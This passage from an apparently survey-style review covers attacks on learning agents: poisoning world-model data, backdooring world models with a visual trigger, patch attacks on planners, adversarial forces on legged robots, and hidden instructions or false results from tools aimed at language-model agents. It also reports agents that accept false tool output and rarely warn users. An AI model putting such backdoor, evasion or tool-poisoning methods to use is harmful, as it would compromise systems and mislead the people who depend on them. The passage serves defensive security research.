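SWAAP lowered the return on all twelve tasks, but the losses were moderate, from 4% on cheetah-run to 25% on dog-run. Its carefully chosen false dynamics didn't always do more harm than random distortion. Random distortion did about twice as much harm on Meta-World push, where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, and about the same amount on stack-cube and lift-cube. On push, it raised the prediction error to 17.6%, almost the same level as SWAAP did, so any loss of accuracy may hurt performance on this task.

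SWAAP, which chooses the false dynamics, has a clearer advantage over random distortion when the attacker cares less about disguise. As $\alpha$ was lowered, SWAAP's effect generally kept growing, while that of random distortion levelled off. On the humanoid-walk task, the return was 868 without an attack, 775 after SWAAP at $\alpha=0.99$, and 521 in further tests at $\alpha=0.9$. Those further tests covered only ten episodes each, and the results varied a great deal between episodes.

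In the same series of tests, the return was 844 when the attacker edited 1% of the log, 739 at 5%, 521 at 10% and 242 at 30%. When Hu and colleagues kept the 500 false entries but enlarged the log from 5,000 to 25,000 entries with clean data, the return rose only from 521 to 679.

They also varied how far ahead the agent planned. With 1,024 candidate plans, the attack reduced the return from 875 to 656 when the agent looked three steps ahead, and from 812 to 87 when it looked six steps ahead, as one would expect if false predictions compound. Longer plans are harder to search, which partly explains why the return at nine steps was only 385 even without an attack. The fall to 75 under attack is therefore less informative.

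Two smaller experiments relaxed the conditions. In one, the attacker prepared the false data with a model trained on the soccer task, while the victim used a different model trained on many tasks. The average return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push, though the spread between episodes was larger than either drop. The other used DINO-WM, an image-based world model, on a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The agent's success rate fell from 92% to 77% when the attacker edited 15% of the data.

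#### Whether screening the data would catch it

Hu and colleagues tested a detector that examines the log before fine-tuning. It uses the clean, pretrained model to compute each entry's residual, then applies CUSUM, a method that adds up evidence of change over time and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. They report the detector's AUC, which measures how well it ranks poisoned runs above clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

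| Task | Weight on disguise ($\alpha$) | AUC | Poisoned runs caught | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Meta-World push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Meta-World push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

On push, the detector caught 20 of 50 runs when the attacker made little effort to disguise the attack. Against the version of the attack used in the main results, it caught 4 of 50 and also flagged 3 of 50 clean runs. The humanoid-walk figures come from only ten poisoned and ten clean runs.

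The poor result at high $\alpha$ is expected because the detector measures the quantity that the attacker tries to keep normal, and both use the same reference model. Hu and colleagues describe their defences as non-adaptive, meaning nobody redesigned them to counter this attack. The results show that one natural detector fails against SWAAP, but not that a detector designed to counter SWAAP would also fail.

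A developer who keeps logs of whole, continuous runs might catch the main version of SWAAP by comparing the two copies of each state. The log records each state once as the result of an action and again as the starting point of the next, and SWAAP changes only the first copy. Hu and colleagues point out this weakness and built a version that changes both. On humanoid-walk, this version reduced the return from 868 to 784 while editing 5% of the log. The data deviated from the clean model's predictions by 10.2%, compared with 9.0% in the main experiment.

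A defence called TRIM, which discards the 20% of entries with the largest residuals before training, whether or not they are false, made the attack more damaging. On humanoid-walk, the average return after the attack was 521 without trimming and 183 with it. Both averages come from ten episodes with standard deviations above 300, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suspect that the edited entries led TRIM to discard genuine ones. If it discarded 1,000 genuine entries and no false ones, the false share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. That alone seems too little to explain the drop, since even a false share of 20% left a return of 317 without trimming. Losing unusual but genuine entries may also have hurt the model.

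The attack was easier to detect after deployment, because the poisoned model's prediction error in the real environment rose on all twelve tasks and more than doubled on push. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the finished model is indistinguishable from a clean one, but they note that an alarm at this stage may come only after the agent has done harm. They measured the average error but didn't test how quickly a run-time alarm would respond to it.

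### TrojanWorld: a backdoor in the model itself

Training a good world model is expensive, so developers may download one. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier who publishes a world model with a hidden backdoor that activates when a certain object comes into view. Daze plants a similar backdoor through a malicious simulator, but TrojanWorld puts it directly into the model's parameters.

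TrojanWorld's trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the agent's camera view but never touches anything, so it doesn't change the results of the agent's actions. The camera also shows the sphere accurately. TrojanWorld is therefore an attack on the model, not on the environment's dynamics or the agent's observations.

The attacker starts with a clean agent, freezes the part that chooses actions, and retrains only the world model with three added aims:

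- When the sphere is visible, the model's output should lead the frozen part to choose the target action.
- When the sphere has never appeared, the output should lead to the same choices as before.
- For several steps after the sphere disappears, the output should still favour the target action.

How the attacker achieves the first aim depends on the agent. For a planner such as TD-MPC2, the attacker raises the scores of imagined plans that begin with the target action above those of the highest-scoring alternatives. DreamerV3 and the related R2-Dreamer each have a policy that acts on the model's estimate of the current state, so the attacker changes that estimate. The added aims for these two agents don't require any false prediction of the next state. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes might therefore detect nothing unusual, although Huang and colleagues didn't test one.

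The next table gives the results on two tasks from DeepMind Control, a benchmark in which agents control simulated bodies. The sphere was visible for 16% of each episode. The distances measure how far the agent's action was from the target action, so a value near zero means the attacker had almost complete control.

| Agent | Distance without a backdoor | Distance while sphere visible | Distance after sphere removed | Loss of return |
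|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.957 | 0.030 | 0.138 | 45% |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.952 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 47% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.883 | 0.217 | 0.866 | 18% |

Without the sphere, the compromised agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal return, so an ordinary performance test would reveal little.

TD-MPC2 recovered almost as soon as the sphere was gone, because it plans afresh from a few recent observations. The other two agents carry a memory from step to step, and the sphere's effect persisted there. When Huang and colleagues left the sphere in view for a whole episode of one task, TD-MPC2's loss still rose from 18% to 99.8%.

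They also tried three defences on DreamerV3 in one task. The first removes rarely used parts of the network and retrains it on clean data. This cut the loss of return from 50% to between 28% and 31%, and the attack's effect faded faster once the sphere had gone, but the attacker still had nearly full control while the sphere was visible. The second, which retrains the agent to rely less on suspicious features, left the backdoor intact and reduced the normal return from 654 to 438. The third, which is meant to reconstruct the trigger and filter it out, changed almost nothing.

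These experiments all ran in simulation, with ten episodes per condition. In a drawer-opening task, the attack always prevented success when the sphere was where it had been in training, but moving the sphere by 2 cm reduced the drop in success rate to between 67% and 80% in three of the four directions tested. Real cameras, changing light and moving objects would add more variation.

### Altered video that corrupts a robot's training

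World models also produce training material for other agents. A developer can give one a few frames of real video and have it generate new demonstrations, or let a robot's policy practise inside it as if it were a simulator. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sells recordings of robots under human control. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a robot trained on them directly would behave safely. But the attacker has made small changes to the video frames that take effect only when someone feeds the frames to a world model. Computing these changes requires access to the model's parameters, which is plausible when the model is public.

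The first attack by Rathbun and colleagues targets models that generate video from an image and a written instruction. It alters the image so that the model responds to a safe instruction as if it had received a dangerous one. They tested it on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public model from Nvidia, with nine objects that a robot arm should not pick up, such as a metal fork next to a plate that is going into the microwave. They made 20 videos per object in each condition and judged them by eye.

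The attack's success depended heavily on how familiar the scene was. With a camera angle slightly different from those in the training data and a vague instruction, the model generated the dangerous action in 42% of videos, averaged over the nine objects. The rate ranged from 5% for a bottle of oil to 100% for a gun. With a familiar angle and a specific instruction, the average was 4%. Without an attack, the rate was about 1% or less. A specific instruction therefore helps the defender, but the attacker can choose unfamiliar scenes.

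Rathbun and colleagues did not get as far as training a robot on these videos, because the clips still contained impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere, and the software for inferring the robot's actions from video was too inaccurate. The result shows that an attacker can control the generated video, but not yet that a robot trained on it would be dangerous.

The second attack targets models that predict what follows from a given action, and it uses the same incentive as Daze. The attacker alters a starting image that contains a trigger object. If the policy being trained picks the target action, the model's predictions stay normal. If it picks a sufficiently different action, the predictions become useless images and the policy can't complete its task.

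Rathbun and colleagues trained policies inside DINO-WM on a task where an agent has to get past a wall, with 5% of the starting images altered. They then tested the policies in the original simulator. The poisoned policies chose the target action much more often than clean ones when the trigger was in view, and performed as well as clean ones when it wasn't. The same approach barely worked on r2Dreamer, which produced believable predictions even from an image of pure noise. The attack succeeded there only when it altered 25% of the starting images and also targeted the model's estimates of future reward.

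The attacker tampers with stored observations, but the effect on the policy in training is environment poisoning, because the policy practises in a world where its actions have false consequences. The attacker does not have to modify the simulator's code or parameters, so a developer who inspected only those would find nothing wrong.

### TRAP: an observation attack on planning

*TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) calls its method a backdoor attack, but I classify it as an observation attack because it changes only the images that a trained agent receives. The attacker adds a small patch to those images and leaves the environment's dynamics, the model's parameters and the training data unchanged.

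Only the best-scoring imagined futures affect the agent's choice, so the attacker designs the patch to lower the highest scores rather than all of them, changing how the futures rank. Against TD-MPC2, the patch cut the return from 635 to 10 on cheetah-run, from 951 to 73 on walker-walk, and from 304 to zero on hopper-hop. A random patch of the same size reduced the return by only 9% on cheetah-run and 2% on walker-walk, but by 51% on hopper-hop.

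The results for DreamerV3 were more mixed. Return fell from 800 to 232 on humanoid-walk, but only from 369 to 330 on dog-run. On four Atari games, a random patch did nearly as much harm as the designed one. In Breakout, for example, the random patch reduced the score by 97% and the designed one by 99%. Those games provide little evidence about how much the ranking matters, since almost any patch ruins the agent's play. Standard image filters weakened the attack but did not stop it.

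SWAAP, TrojanWorld and the altered training videos are all attacks carried out before the agent is deployed. TRAP only perturbs what a trained agent sees, as do the attacks in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) and *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026). *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* includes a "dynamic shift" attack, in which small changes to an image make the model predict, for example, that each action will have the opposite of its real effect. Despite its name, this attack changes only the model's predictions, not the environment's dynamics.

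### Are model-based agents more exposed?

If an agent plans with a world model, an attacker can also target the model's parameters, the data that update it and the images from which it starts its predictions. In their work on robust world models, Rathbun and colleagues call the model a "centralized point of failure" because it may be used to plan actions, train policies and check whether a policy is safe. They tested the safety check on r2Dreamer. Given an altered starting image, the model ranked a plan made for a different situation above the right one in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Retraining the part of the model that reads images reduced this to between 7% and 15%.

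The experiments with SWAAP, TrojanWorld and TRAP don't establish that model-free agents are safer, because none of them tested the same attack on a model-free agent. False records of the next state can mislead model-free learners too. The victim in the attack on DINO-WM was trained with PPO, a model-free algorithm, and was exposed because its developer had replaced the simulator with a learned model.

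A model-based agent can also compare its predictions with what happens, and this check reveals SWAAP's effect on the deployed model. On push, the prediction error rose from 8% to 17%, which an operator who had recorded the normal level could have noticed. A model-free agent would need a separate model to make the same check.

But a corrupted model is unreliable for detecting changes in the environment. Suppose the hospital robot's model was trained on false log entries and now predicts that a command to drive two metres will move the robot only one. On a dry floor the robot covers two metres, so the residual (the difference between the predicted and actual distance) is one metre, which raises a false alarm. If someone then pours oil on the floor and the robot covers only one metre, the residual is zero and the attack goes undetected.

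A detector can check new data against an older copy of the model that the data can't change. Hu and colleagues tested such a detector, but SWAAP evaded it because the attacker had the same copy and fitted the false entries to it. A copy that the attacker has never seen might do better. However, developers usually fine-tune a model because something has changed, such as the robot's load or the building it works in. The old copy would then predict many genuine entries badly, making the false ones harder to pick out. The experiments largely avoided this problem because their fine-tuning data came from the task that the model had already learned, so genuine entries had normal residuals.

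## Run-time tampering with forces, friction and terrain

An attacker who can't reach an agent's training data or world model may still change the conditions in which it works, for example by pushing a robot, adding weight to it or oiling the floor. Experiments on such attacks grew out of a training method meant to make robots more robust.

### Training against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies that would keep working when friction or mass differed from the simulator's settings. They reasoned that such a difference acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force opposing a foot's movement. They therefore trained a second agent, the adversary, to apply forces that lower the first agent's reward. The two agents take turns learning, because an agent trained against a fixed adversary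 could just learn to counter the particular forces that adversary applies.

In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to exploit momentum by pushing the pole in the direction the cart was already moving. The cart then had to speed up to keep the pole upright, and risked leaving its permitted area.

Even when nothing disturbed the finished agent, training this way raised the best policy's return from 5,093 to 5,444 on HalfCheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on Walker2d. Returns stayed about the same on three other tasks. The policies also coped better with changed mass and friction, and with a new adversary trained against them. All these tests took place in simulation.

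How well the method works depends on the adversary's strength. Pinto and colleagues warn that an adversary with too much force can always prevent the agent from doing its task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the agent, which makes training unstable. The protection can also be weak. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), driving policies trained with this method earned about as much reward against a new adversary as ordinary ones did. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) found that training with a single adversary protected reasonably well against random noise in the agent's actions, but training with a group of adversaries protected better against a learned attack.

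### Toppling a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against finished controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They rewarded the adversaries mainly for making the robot fall. When they instead rewarded them for lowering the robot's reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done, the robot walked badly but didn't fall.

Their first experiment used only forces. In simulation, a simple controller walked across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, roughly the weight of 10 kg, and toppled it every time. Four standard tests, which used constant, changing or brief pushes within the same limits, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. Passing tests with random pushes is therefore weak evidence that a controller can withstand well-timed ones. A controller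 trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks but still fell.

Random and optimised disturbances don't always differ this much. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compared them on a simulated small aircraft. Its learned controller strayed from the path by at most 6.5 metres on average when the aerodynamics varied at random, and by 8.0 metres when an adversary chose the variations.

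The walking robot was much harder for people to topple than for a learned adversary. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to attack the simple controller. The volunteers used joysticks to push the simulated robot and change its sideways and turning commands. Only three made it fall, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the learned adversary.

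The second target was a much sturdier controller from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. Shi and colleagues tampered with it through three channels.

| What the adversary changed | Limit | Kind of tampering | Tested on the real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons per axis | Dynamics attack | No |
| The robot's estimate of its orientation | 3° per axis | Observation attack | Yes |
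| The user's velocity commands | 0.5 m/s, and 0.5 radians per second for turning | False instructions | Yes |

The commands in the last row specify where the robot should go. Changing them differs from intercepting a motor command because the robot's own decisions still have their usual effects.

In simulation, attacks within these limits toppled the robot when they used any two channels, but not when they used only one. The small forces on the feet therefore worked only when combined with false orientation readings or hostile commands.

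On the real robot, the researchers attacked only the orientation estimate and the commands, because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The robot lost its balance when the orientation error could reach 3°, but not when they limited it to 2°, which matched the simulation. To protect the hardware, they stopped the attack just before the robot fell. An error of 3° is plausible, since the robot's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much on flat ground. The experiment is good evidence that observation and command tampering can carry over to hardware, but it doesn't test a dynamics attack.

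Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting an adversary that used all three channels. New adversaries failed to topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. It also resisted them on the real robot while an operator applied extra disturbances. It stayed balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost its balance. Retraining changed the average error in following commands by less than 0.01 metres per second.

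Retraining protects best against the attacks it includes. In the experiment with the simple controller, the researchers first retrained the robot against an adversary that could push towards only one side. When they allowed pushes towards both sides, a new adversary found the unprotected side and toppled the robot again. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness.

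The force attacks also assume an unusually capable attacker. It receives the same inputs as the controller, which in the force-only experiment include the position and speed of every joint. It can also adjust its forces at every control step, which is 50 times a second in the three-channel experiment. A bystander couldn't do this to a real robot's feet, though an intruder who controlled the motors, as in some industrial sabotage, might come closer.

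The adversary could also use terrain without altering it. In a simulation with stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge of a step before making it fall, so an attacker who can steer a robot may not need to tamper with the ground.

### Keeping the task solvable

An adversary that makes the task impossible gives an agent nothing useful to learn. The limit that Schott and colleagues place on a robust planner's imagined attacker also prevents this, and they call attacks within it reward-preserving. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best value the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if

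$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the value under the strongest attack allowed. With $\alpha=1$ the attack can do no harm, and with $\alpha=0$ it has its full strength.

The hospital robot again chooses between a corridor and a longer route. The corridor is worth 9 normally and 6 under the worst attack, while the long route is always worth 7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attacker must leave the corridor worth at least $6+0.6\times3=7.8$. The attacker can then raise the chance of a slip from 0.1 to 0.22, but not to 0.4, and the robot still does better in the corridor. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the attacker can reduce the corridor's value to 6.9, so the robot learns to take the long route.

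In general, an agent switches to a safer action if the action gains more in the worst case than about $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times what it loses under normal conditions. Here the long route gains 1 in the worst case and loses 2 under normal conditions, so the robot switches when $\alpha$ is below one third. A trainer can therefore use $\alpha$ to set how much safety counts against normal performance.

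Larger problems require estimating these values. Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the agent's return for each attack strength, then search for the greatest strength that preserves the required share. Attacks can therefore be strong where the agent can recover, but must stay weak where a small disturbance would be fatal.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, but only with observation attacks. After 30 million further training steps, agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 kept strong returns across the range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly to attacks of that strength. The agent trained with $\alpha=0.6$ also outperformed agents trained at random strengths, with and without an attack. These results come from three training runs per setting. They tested attacks on dynamics only in the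 gridworld mentioned earlier and leave larger tests to future work.

### Moving objects before the agent starts

An attacker may be able to interfere only once, before the agent begins. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study this case in Overcooked, a cooking game in which one policy controls two characters who make and serve onion soup. The attacker can make up to three changes to the kitchen, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. It has access to the policy and picks the changes it expects to disrupt the agent's usual actions most.

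This attack changes the starting state but not the transition function. It is like leaving a trolley in the corridor before the hospital robot looks. The agent sees the objects accurately, and they behave as usual.

The table shows average scores in two of the six kitchens.

| Kitchen and training | No added objects | Random objects | Objects chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, ordinary training | 400 | 36 | 5 |
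| Cross, varied starting states | 392 | 173 | 91 |
| Cross, Wang and Liu's defence | 460 | 279 | 196 |
| Coordination Ring, ordinary training | 342 | 88 | 37 |
| Coordination Ring, varied starting states | 312 | 240 | 221 |
| Coordination Ring, Wang and Liu's defence | 373 | 270 | 197 |

Random objects caused most of the loss in score. In the Cross kitchen they cut the ordinary agent's score by 91%, and the attacker's choices raised the loss to 99%. The agent had always started with empty counters, so almost any unfamiliar object could disrupt it. The loss was therefore due more to narrow training than to the attacker's skill.

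Wang and Liu's defence first teaches the agent to act in the altered kitchens much as it did in the original. The agent then succeeds often enough to learn from reinforcement learning on a mixture of starting states. Under the chosen attack, the defence scored higher than training on varied starting states alone in four of the six kitchens, though two of those differences were small. The experiment used a two-dimensional game, and Wang and Liu leave real-world tests to future work.

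### Tests on physical machines

Researchers have published very few tests in which an optimised attack changes the physics that a real robot faces. The clearest example is *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), which alters an object's shape so that a particular planned grasp fails. The method shifts the object's weight relative to the gripper to make it harder to lift, and changes the surface near the fingers to make the grip less stable. It also penalises rough deformations so that the new shape still looks plausible.

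In simulation, the new shapes raised the minimum grip force for two-finger grasps on 14 of 20 objects, including a knife, for which it rose from 9.9 to 39.9. The minimum force fell for the other six, including a toy aeroplane. Wang and colleagues also validated the attack on real objects. The attacker must know the grasp in advance and supply the altered object, and the attack isn't meant to make the object hard to hold with every other grasp.

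Other physical demonstrations tamper with the robot's training or vision instead. The TurtleBot collision came from a policy with a backdoor. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) also attacks during training, by changing the invisible shape that a simulator uses to calculate an object's collisions. This lowered the success rate on real hardware by an average of 62 percentage points across three objects, although the real objects were unaltered. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) and *Beyond the Patch* (2026) disrupt real robots with printed patterns that mislead their vision.

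Most hardware tests that change forces, loads or surfaces have no attacker. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) flew a 31.5-gram drone with up to 25% extra mass, with off-centre weights and with a swinging load. *ADAPT* (2026) hung weights of 1 to 4 kg from a humanoid robot's hand, and *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) tested a walking robot with a 3 kg load, pushes and grass. *ADP* (2026) measured a humanoid's recovery from strong pushes in simulation, and demonstrated it on the real robot without measuring it. In *MAGICS* (Wang and Hu, 2024), a person tugged at a robot from different angles. A policy trained against simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons kept control, while a comparison policy failed under weaker tugs.

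The most severe of these tests needed no optimisation. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 15 kg on a two-legged robot that weighs 19 kg and had trained with at most 3 kg of extra load. It failed in all five trials with the load and in all five on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The researchers then collected about 30 minutes of data in each condition, fitted a world model to it and retrained the policy inside that model. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oil. A robot that met an oily floor unexpectedly wouldn't have time to collect that data.

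In their simulations, training a policy in advance on a range of loads and friction worked badly. The range included both conditions, but the policy walked on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure. This resembles the excessive caution that robust planning produces when the uncertainty set is large. Estimating the floor's friction from the robot's movements was also unreliable. The method gave a coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy trained on that estimate failed every time.

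Anyone with access to the building could oil a floor or overload a robot, but few attackers would have the control needed for the optimised pushes in simulation. However, a 15 kg load is easy to notice, and Dai and colleagues didn't look for the smallest load or patch of oil that would make their robot fall.

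## Experiments with tools and APIs that deceive language-model agents

To change the physics around a robot, an attacker has to reach the robot or its surroundings. Attacking a software agent can be easier, because the owner of a tool decides both what the tool does and what it reports. Four studies from 2026 tested how often language-model agents accept false results from tools and how well defences catch harmful tools.

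### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so another program carries out its actions. That program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a payment tool with an account number and an amount. The program runs the tool and adds its output to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another request or gives its final answer.

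The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The host is the application people use, such as Claude Desktop. Clients inside the host maintain connections to servers, which are programs that offer tools. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also adopted the protocol, and within about a year one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports more than three million weekly downloads of the protocol's software package. An agent can therefore use tools from developers its user knows nothing about.

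Some tools run on the developer's computers and others on the user's device. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that a tool on the user's device normally can't see the user's request unless the model passes it as an input. But the tool inherits the agent's other privileges, including access to files, which often contain passwords and API keys.

### Three attacks that share the name "tool poisoning"

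Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier. An attacker could hide an instruction in the payment tool's description, such as one to include private information with every payment. The client passes the description to the model, which may obey the instruction. This is an input attack because it changes what the agent decides to do, while the tool itself may work as promised. Huang and colleagues use "tool poisoning" in this sense. Five of the seven MCP clients they examined didn't check descriptions for hidden instructions before passing them on, and the protocol doesn't require them to. Some clients ask the user to approve each call, but the user may have to scroll sideways to see everything the call will send.

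An attacker could instead make a search tool return the wrong account number for the supplier. This is an observation attack, because the supplier's real account hasn't changed and the payment tool correctly sends the money to the account number it was given.

In a dynamics attack, the agent supplies the right account number but the payment tool sends the money somewhere else, as in the earlier example. Such a tool will usually also report a false result to hide the theft. This needs no further access, because the same developer wrote the code that makes the payment and the code that reports it.

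The two attacks can still occur separately. A search tool or a calculator is not meant to change anything in the world, so its owner can only falsify the answer. A payment tool can make the right payment and report it accurately, without reporting that it also copied the user's passwords.

### False evidence and invented papers

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, placed a program between agents and their tools to alter what the tools returned. They call this attack Adversarial Environmental Injection. The attacker can't see or change the agent's instructions or parameters. They did more than 11,000 runs, most of them with five models from 2024.

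In one set of experiments, agents searched for evidence and judged whether claims were true. Without an attack, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. When an attacker poisoned one of every ten search results, the error rate rose to 40.2%. It reached 55.8% with three poisoned results and 57.9% with five. False evidence misled agents more often when it was written like a neutral news report than when it was written like formal academic prose or rumour.

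In the other set, agents reviewed the literature on a topic using a database of 9,878 real papers. The attacker added fake papers that cited one another in a circle, so an agent that followed their references would keep returning to the same fake papers. Each agent could make at most ten tool calls.

| Model | Wrong verdicts with five of ten results poisoned | Runs that reached a fake paper | Same, counting only runs that followed references |
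|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% |

Llama 3 looks safe in the middle column only because it rarely used its tools. It followed references in 8 of 450 runs and reached a fake paper in 7 of those 8.

Both experiments are observation attacks, since the facts and the real citation record stay the same. The fake papers come closer to a dynamics attack because they also change where each step of the agent's search leads.

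Only 0.9% of runs kept returning to the same fake papers, although the paper's abstract describes agents collapsing into infinite loops. Agents that reached a fake paper retrieved about four papers in total, two of them fake. The main harm was wasted effort and reviews that cited nonexistent papers.

In the abstract, Zhan and colleagues also state that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but their table doesn't support this. Among the models other than Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both attacks, and Qwen2.5 had the highest rates in the first two columns. In the body of the paper, they make the weaker claim that the two vulnerabilities are independent. They trained a classifier to predict when one attack would succeed and tested it on the other. Its AUC was 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, little better than chance. This suggests that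 different features of a run matter for each attack. Models that are good at resisting one attack may still be better at resisting the other, and five models are too few to settle that.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the main tests on five models from late 2025 and early 2026, with about 100 runs per model for each attack. The average rate of wrong verdicts was 42.5%, down from 58.4% in the original tests, but agents still reached a fake paper in 72.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates on both tests, so there was again no sign of a trade-off between the two. Fake papers made up about 19% of their retrievals, compared with 57% for Qwen3.5.

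In a further experiment, agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were worded cautiously, such as with "results suggest", and 6.8% of the same claims when they were worded confidently. An attacker might therefore suppress a true claim just by hedging it. However, the evidence is weak because the percentages imply only about ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording.

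### Agents that abandon correct answers

Agents use tools because their own knowledge is limited, so accepting a false result from a tool isn't always poor judgment. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often a false result replaced an answer that the model got right on its own.

The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 and 2026 with three tools. The models used a web search to answer 418 factual questions, a second language model to summarise documents, and a code executor to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers replaced the relevant content with false but plausible content. For example, a search for the German chancellor returned the name of a former chancellor. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

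| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the false content | Adopted it where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The findings for search are the hardest to interpret. The researchers removed the correct answer from the search output, so an agent could check that output only against its memory. If a fact may have changed since the model's training, believing the search output is often reasonable.

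The arithmetic results are better evidence of misplaced trust, because the correct answer to a sum doesn't change over time. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems alone, but gave the executor's false answer on 60.2% of those it could solve. On average, the 14 models adopted the executor's output 24.5% of the time even when it was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101.

The source of the number also seemed to matter. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the false results from the executor, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user supplied them in the prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt for the executor told the models to use the executor.

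The models often detected that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models gave a false arithmetic answer. The reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 88% of these runs for one model and 96% for the other, and the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content from the search or the executor included a warning to the user. More than half of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B.

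Larger models did somewhat better, but in a smaller search test with 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted between 49% and 59% of the false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they adopted between 33% and 40%. None of the four studies tested the stronger models that laboratories have since released.

Yang and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts of six models:

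| Instruction | False content adopted: search | False content adopted: summaries | False content adopted: code | Accuracy with honest search | Accuracy with honest summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare returns with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify conflicting returns with more calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
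| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

Asking the agent to verify results helped a little and didn't reduce accuracy when the tools worked correctly. But the agent made its extra calls to the same corrupted executor, which multiplied its output by the same hidden factor every time, so repeating a calculation gave the same false result. The agent could have detected the tampering by asking the executor to print the number 1.

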